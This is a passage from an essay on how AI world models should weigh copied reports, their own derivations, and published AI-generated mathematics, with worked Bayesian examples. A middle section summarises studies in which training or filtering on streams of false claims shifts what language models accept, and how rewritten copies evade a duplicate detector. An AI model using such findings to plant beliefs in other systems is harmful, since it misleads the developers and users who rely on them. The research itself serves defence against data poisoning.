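GPT-5.5's mistake with the medical papers looks similar. It could identify the shared trial but didn't allow for it in its assessment, and it improved when the prompt told it to group the papers by trial. The causes may differ, but the resemblance suggests that testing whether a person or a model can recognise a shared source is a poor way to find out whether they will double-count it.

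### What a prompt cannot show about training

The tests of language models described so far put the reports, and usually their sources, in a single prompt. During training, the drug trial and the papers that quote the model's answer would normally appear in different batches, separated by many unrelated documents. Each training step makes the text in its own batch more probable, and ordinary training doesn't require the model to compare a paper with the trial it depends on. A model that ignores a labelled copy in a prompt could therefore still learn from that copy in training.

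The evidence in these prompts also tends to be new to the model. Bara and Metales and colleagues deliberately used fictional companies and people. A successor model, by contrast, would already have learned from the drug trial and would need to recognise that a quotation repeats it. Ordinary training keeps no separate record of what each document contributed, so the model may be unable to tell.

Some evidence suggests that repetition in training changes what models accept. Churina and colleagues (2025), cited by Metales and colleagues, continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on texts with increasing shares of false claims. The number of beliefs that changed rose sharply with the share of false text. The study did not compare copies with independent reports, so it doesn't show whether the models treat them differently.

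Developers could remove copies before training instead of relying on the model's judgment. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that learns from a stream of news, with a judge model that accepts or rejects claims. Giving the judge only one report from each detected chain of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

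The filter has to find the copies first. A detector based on similar text found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but it found none of the rewrites when three language models each rewrote 200 articles. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that checks whether a later report mentions names missing from the earlier one. This test separated most machine rewrites from independent reports, but recognised only 17% of the ordinary articles that shared a source.

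On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies before filtering. After filtering with both tests, it accepted 9% of the lies spread by copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. A paper that quotes a world model alongside new measurements would also contain many new details, so it could easily pass as independent.

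A direct test of re-ingestion, which none of these experiments included, would train two copies of the same model on the original drug trial. One copy would then train on ten papers that quote the model's 80%, and the other on ten papers that report independent positive trials. All the papers would state their sources. If the training used provenance correctly, the first copy would stay at odds of 4 to 1, and the second would reach about four million to 1.

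## Whether a bounded reasoner learns from its own derivations

An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows every consequence of its data, so it can't learn anything from a calculation. A *bounded reasoner* can't compute all the consequences of what it knows, and it is often right to revise its beliefs after a proof or a calculation. Because all actual world models are bounded, they may have something to learn from their own derivations, even though the derivations add no evidence to the data.

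### Logical omniscience

Under the rules of probability, every logical truth has a probability of 1. The claim that the billionth digit of π is 7 is either a logical truth or a contradiction, so an ideal reasoner must give it a probability of 1 or 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give it 10%. Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

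The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a reasoner's probabilities can change through thought alone. He called them *evolving probabilities*, and later *dynamic* ones. In chess, one of his examples, the rules already determine the result of a position under perfect play, but the probability a player assigns to winning changes as they think through the moves.

Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, instead weakened the rules so that a statement counts as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false. Someone who knows two premises but hasn't put them together may then give the conclusion a probability below 1. The weaker rules permit a probability of 10% for the digit of π, but they don't determine which number to choose.

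### The problem of old evidence

Clark Glymour described a related problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1915, Einstein derived this excess from general relativity, and physicists took it as strong support for the theory. But if a reasoner already knows a fact E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | T) = 1 for any theory T, so Bayes' rule gives

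P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T).

A fact that everyone knew could apparently not support a new theory at all.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory entails Mercury's known orbit. Garber let statements of the form "theory T entails evidence E" have probabilities between 0 and 1, and showed that this is consistent with the axioms of probability. Learning the entailment can then raise the probability of T, depending on the reasoner's other beliefs.

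One objection is that physicists still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, although they have known the derivation for a century. Garber's reply explains why opinions changed in 1915, but not why the orbit supports the theory today. Explaining that requires comparing the theory's probability with what it would have been without the evidence from the orbit.

This comparison is built into the posterior that Scientist AI is trained to approximate, which Bengio and colleagues define as a fixed prior conditioned on the whole dataset. The orbit therefore counts once in favour of any theory that predicts it, whether someone invented the theory before or after the measurement. A trained network could still miss this support if it had never derived the theory's predictions.

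### What one calculation should change

Suppose the blood-pressure drug works either by relaxing the arteries or by making the kidneys remove more salt. The two theories start out equally likely. The trial report mentions that patients' pulses rose slightly, which has a probability of 0.2 under the kidney theory. Under the artery theory, the probability depends on equations that nobody has solved. It is 0.8 if the equations imply a faster pulse and 0.2 if they don't.

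A reasoner who considers both solutions equally likely before solving the equations gives the pulse result a probability of 0.5 under the artery theory. The odds for the artery theory are then 0.5 to 0.2, a probability of 71%. Someone then solves the equations and finds that they imply a faster pulse. The odds become 0.8 to 0.2, a probability of 80%. The opposite solution would have lowered the probability to 50%.

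Explaining this change by treating the derivation as evidence can lead to double-counting. The solution multiplied the odds by 1.6, so a reasoner could record it as an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. This gives the right answer the first time. But if every copy of the solution carried that ratio, five printouts would raise the odds from 2.5:1 to 26:1. An ideal reasoner, whose odds were 4:1 from the start, would also become overconfident.

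According to a rival account, a derivation only corrects a badly computed posterior, because the data supported 80% all along and the reasoner has just now noticed. This explains why a second printout changes nothing. However, it implies that 71% was a mistake, when it was a sensible estimate for someone who couldn't solve the equations. It also gives no guidance on how much to trust a solution that may contain an error.

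The most useful account treats the derivation as evidence about a logical fact, which can then change beliefs about the world. The logical fact here is that the equations imply a faster pulse. The trial had already raised its probability from 50% to 71%, because the observed rise was most likely if the artery theory was true and its equations implied a faster pulse. (With these numbers, the theory and the logical fact happen to have the same probability.) Before anyone solves the equations, the reasoner's expected probability for the artery theory after the solution is

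0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.50 = 0.71.

The calculation is therefore not expected to move the probability in either direction, just like a new observation.

This account also works for unreliable derivations. A derivation that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the logical fact by 4, from 2.5:1 to 10:1, which raises the probability of the artery theory from 71% to 77%. Further derivations can bring it closer to 80%, which is what the trial supports once the equations are solved, but raising it above 80% would take data from new patients.

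### Logical induction

The pulse example assumed a probability of 50% for the unsolved equations. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), proposes a standard for judging such probabilities, based on an imaginary market in mathematical statements.

A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner posts a price for every share, which is its probability that the statement is true. A trader is any efficiently computable rule for buying and selling at these prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit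 its market.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such a reasoner converge over time and become consistent with one another. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities before the prover reaches them. For remote digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, provided no efficient rule can predict them better.

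The criterion also rules out a predictable form of double-counting. Suppose the reasoner gives one statement after another a probability of 80%, and always raises it to 94% after someone repeats that estimate. A trader could buy a share in each statement at 80 cents before the repetition and sell it at 94 cents afterwards. The trader would gain 14 cents each time, whether or not the statements were true, so the reasoner would fail the criterion.

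Logical induction's guarantee applies only in the long run, and a reasoner may be badly wrong about any particular statement for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use. Logical induction shows that coherent learning from proofs is possible, but it doesn't give developers a formula for how much to trust five derivations of the same result.

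### Computed values as data

Probabilistic numerics, a more practical field, applies Bayesian statistics to calculations. It treats the output of each computationally intensive step as a data point about an unknown numerical answer. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) describe the approach in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*.

Suppose a researcher wants the drug's average effect over two equally large age groups, and a long simulation gives the effect for one group at a time. The first run gives a fall of 6 mmHg for younger patients. If the researcher expects the older group's effect to differ from this by about 6 mmHg in either direction, their estimate of the average is 6 mmHg with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. A second run gives 12 mmHg for older patients, so the simulation's average is exactly 9 mmHg. Neither run added patient data, but both reduced the researcher's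 uncertainty about what the simulation implies.

Running the simulation again for younger patients would give 6 mmHg again, so it should not change the estimate. Ordinary Monte Carlo averaging picks inputs at random and averages the outputs, so it can count the same result twice. If it picks the younger group twice and the older group once, the estimate is (6 + 6 + 12)/3, or 8 mmHg. Anthony O'Hagan objected to this double-counting in *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987). Monte Carlo still works with many random picks, because the repetitions even out and the estimate approaches 9 mmHg. But a reasoner that records which inputs it has tried can get a more accurate estimate from fewer runs.

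The saving requires a record of each calculation's input, which is a form of provenance. It also requires the calculation to be deterministic. If the simulation used random numbers, a second run with new ones would give more information about its average output.

### Information relative to computing power

By the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information about the world, but the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define information for a reader who can run only a limited class V of prediction rules. The usable information in X about Y is

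I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the best average logarithmic score that any rule in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the best it can achieve with X. Lower scores are better. If V contains every possible rule, the definition gives ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a dataset contains the drug trial only in encrypted form, and breaking the cipher would take centuries. A reader with unlimited computing power could extract the trial's full 0.28 bits of information about whether the drug works, but a real reader could extract none. Decrypting the file gives the real reader all 0.28 bits, so processing can increase usable information. A second decrypted copy still adds nothing for a reader who can read the first.

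A quoted probability can also help a bounded successor, but only by correcting its calculation. Suppose the successor has the same trial result and prior as its predecessor, but a hurried approximation gives it 70% instead of 80%. If it has reliable information that the older model computed more carefully, it should move from 70% towards 80%, but not past it. Treating the quotation as a second trial would multiply its odds of 2.33 to 1 by 4 and raise its probability to 90%.

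*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea to explain how a model can improve by training on its own answers. Language models are often better at judging an answer than at writing one. A developer can therefore have a model write many answers and train it on those it rates highest, so that it can later produce such answers without the search. This training adds no outside information and doesn't guarantee calibration. In the trivia experiment described earlier, training on the most confident half of a model's answers left it overconfident.

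*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into patterns that a time-limited observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. By this measure, a deterministic computation can create learnable structure. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves are a familiar example, since everything in their games follows from the rules.

A chess program can learn so much from its own games because the rules determine which moves are good. With unlimited self-play, it could in principle solve chess. One trial of a drug doesn't determine whether it works, so a world model with unlimited computing power would still assign an 80% probability that the drug works.

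### Five derivations that agree

People often ask a language model the same question several times and trust an answer more if it recurs. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a Bayesian rule. It assigns a confidence to each answer, multiplies the confidences as if the answers were independent evidence, and stops asking once one candidate scores high enough. On five reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 6.7 calls per question instead of 16, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a majority vote over all 16.

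If there are two possible answers and each response has a confidence of 0.8, five agreeing responses have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of 99.9%. Aghazadeh and colleagues treat the formula as an exact posterior only under ideal assumptions, and otherwise as a scoring rule, which can pick the right answer without giving an accurate probability that it is right.

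Suppose that on 10% of questions, the model has a misconception that makes all its derivations wrong. On the other 90%, each derivation independently has a one in nine chance of error. A single derivation is then right with probability 0.9 × 8/9, or 80%, so its likelihood ratio is 4 as before. The probability that five derivations all call a claim true is

0.9 × (8/9)⁵ = 0.499 if the claim is true, and

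0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ = 0.100 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio is 5.0 instead of 1,024. The five derivations provide as much evidence as about 1.16 independent ones, and starting from even odds, the correct probability is 83%.

Two agreeing derivations have a ratio of 6.4, which is higher than the ratio for five, and with ten the ratio falls to 2.8. This is because a model without the misconception would still slip occasionally, so a long run of perfect agreement starts to suggest a shared mistake. The effective-number formula for normal errors misses this effect, because in it another report never reduces the total.

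A second derivation can add some evidence because it might have exposed a slip in the first. A copy of the first derivation couldn't have exposed one, so its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of a photocopied trial report. Rereading a proof can still help someone who didn't follow it the first time or who now notices a gap, but that reader has done a new calculation.

A restated guess is weaker than either. If someone who has only the trial report and the 71% estimate writes "The equations probably imply a faster pulse", the sentence contains no steps that anyone could check, and repeating it doesn't test anything.

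A reader who checks a proof by computer doesn't need to know its provenance to judge whether the theorem is true, as they would with other reports, because the check gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Running the check again leaves the theorem's probability at practically 1.

The table applies these cases to the pulse example, in which the reasoner initially assigns 71% probability to both the logical fact and the artery theory.

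| What the reasoner receives | Odds that the equations imply a faster pulse | Probability of the artery theory |
|---|---|---|
| The old guess, restated five times | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| One unchecked derivation | 10 to 1 | 77% |
| The same derivation, copied five times | 10 to 1 | 77% |
| Five agreeing derivations with correlated mistakes | 12.5 to 1 | 78% |
| A computer-checked proof | practically certain | 80% |

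If the reasoner counted the five derivations as independent, its odds for the logical fact would be 2,560 to 1, but the probability of the artery theory would still be only 80%. The overcounting does more harm when the derivations are wrong. The correct probability is then 50%, and one correct derivation would reduce the odds only to 640 to 1.

### Inference training and proof sketches in Scientist AI

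Scientist AI needs to distinguish evidence about the world from evidence about a calculation because its neural network only approximates the posterior. According to Bengio and colleagues, the network gets closer to the posterior with more compute, not more data. Their 2025 proposal suggests that the system could also give confidence intervals around its probabilities to show how much error limited computation may have introduced.

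Simulated data can improve this approximation. In the two-theory drug example, the correct probability that the next patient improves is 54%, but a poorly trained inference machine might answer 60% because it has considered only the theory that the drug works. Developers can train it on simulated patients, drawing a new theory for each one. The share who improve is typically within about 1.6 percentage points of 54% after 1,000 patients, and within about 0.16 points after 100,000.

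The 1,000 simulated patients are evidence about the result of a sum, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, which the world model's probabilities already determine, but not about whether the drug works. Developers can therefore use simulated data to train the inference machine, but they should not add them to the observations that determine the world model's posterior. If they added these patients, the world model would become practically certain that the drug works, as in the earlier example of a frozen model.

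The neural network in the 2026 version can answer a question by returning a probability directly or by averaging over intermediate statements proposed by the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues give a proof sketch as an example of such a statement, and argue that a good sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's direct estimate does.

For example, the network might give a conjecture 60% at first. The Explainer then proposes a sketch that rests on a simpler lemma. The network gives the lemma 90%, and gives the conjecture 95% if the lemma is true and 50% if it is false. The new estimate is

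0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

A perfectly consistent network would have assigned the conjecture a probability of 90.5% from the start. The sketch helps if the network's probabilities for the small steps are more accurate than its probability for the whole conjecture.

Because the system averages over sketches instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios, ten rewordings of this sketch would still give 90.5%. Averaging protects less against errors that the sketches share. The same network evaluates every step, so a misconception about the lemma would affect every sketch that uses it. An Explainer that mostly found favourable sketches could also raise the estimate, even though a search for objections might have found a flaw.

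If someone published the sketch, it would enter a later dataset as a communication act, because a sketch is not a proven statement. The later model could then reuse the argument without finding it again. The 90.5% in the same article would give no further evidence to a model that had evaluated the sketch itself. If a mathematician turned the sketch into a full proof and a computer checked it, the theorem could enter the dataset as a fact.

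### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts are public, so later models may well train on them.

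An ideal successor model would learn no mathematics from the 700 AI-generated mathematical works that OpenAI published, because every correct result already follows from the axioms. A bounded successor could learn a lot, because it would not have to repeat the search for proofs. It could also learn errors, since a computer has checked only some of the proofs. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

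OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend says he was not surprised that one error had spread across several manuscripts.

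The withdrawn papers are a real example of derivations that share a mistake. The two dependent papers assumed that the construction was sound, so they were not evidence for it. Suppose a later model had read all three papers before the withdrawal and counted each as an independent derivation with a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, it would have put the odds that the construction was sound at 64 to 1.

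Some of the families contain alternative proofs of one result, which poses a similar problem. Two proofs that use different methods are better evidence than one, but the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake in each. OpenAI has said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that such claims remain unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

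A later model would also need a track record for the manuscripts that no computer has checked. Only three of the 722 papers (0.4%) had been withdrawn after one day, but that is a poor guide to the eventual number of errors. Infobae reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how the company selected the published results and how often the model's attempts succeed.

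Formal checking will take time. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that independent experts also need to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

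A formal check also doesn't establish where a proof's ideas came from. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model produced a Lean certificate for each of the ten arguments. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This doesn't make the theorems less certain, but a reader who treated either result as independent support for the ideas in those papers would be double-counting them.

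An existing proof can be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the list's maintainer didn't know about. A dataset containing both the old papers and the announcement could record two derivations of each result when there was only one.

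Developers who include the 722 manuscripts in a dataset could store each Lean-checked theorem once, as a proven statement, after confirming that it matches the paper. They could store the other claims as communication acts, recording the model, the family and the version date. The version matters because OpenAI keeps earlier versions public after a correction, as The Free Press Journal reports, so a web crawler could collect a faulty proof with or without its correction.
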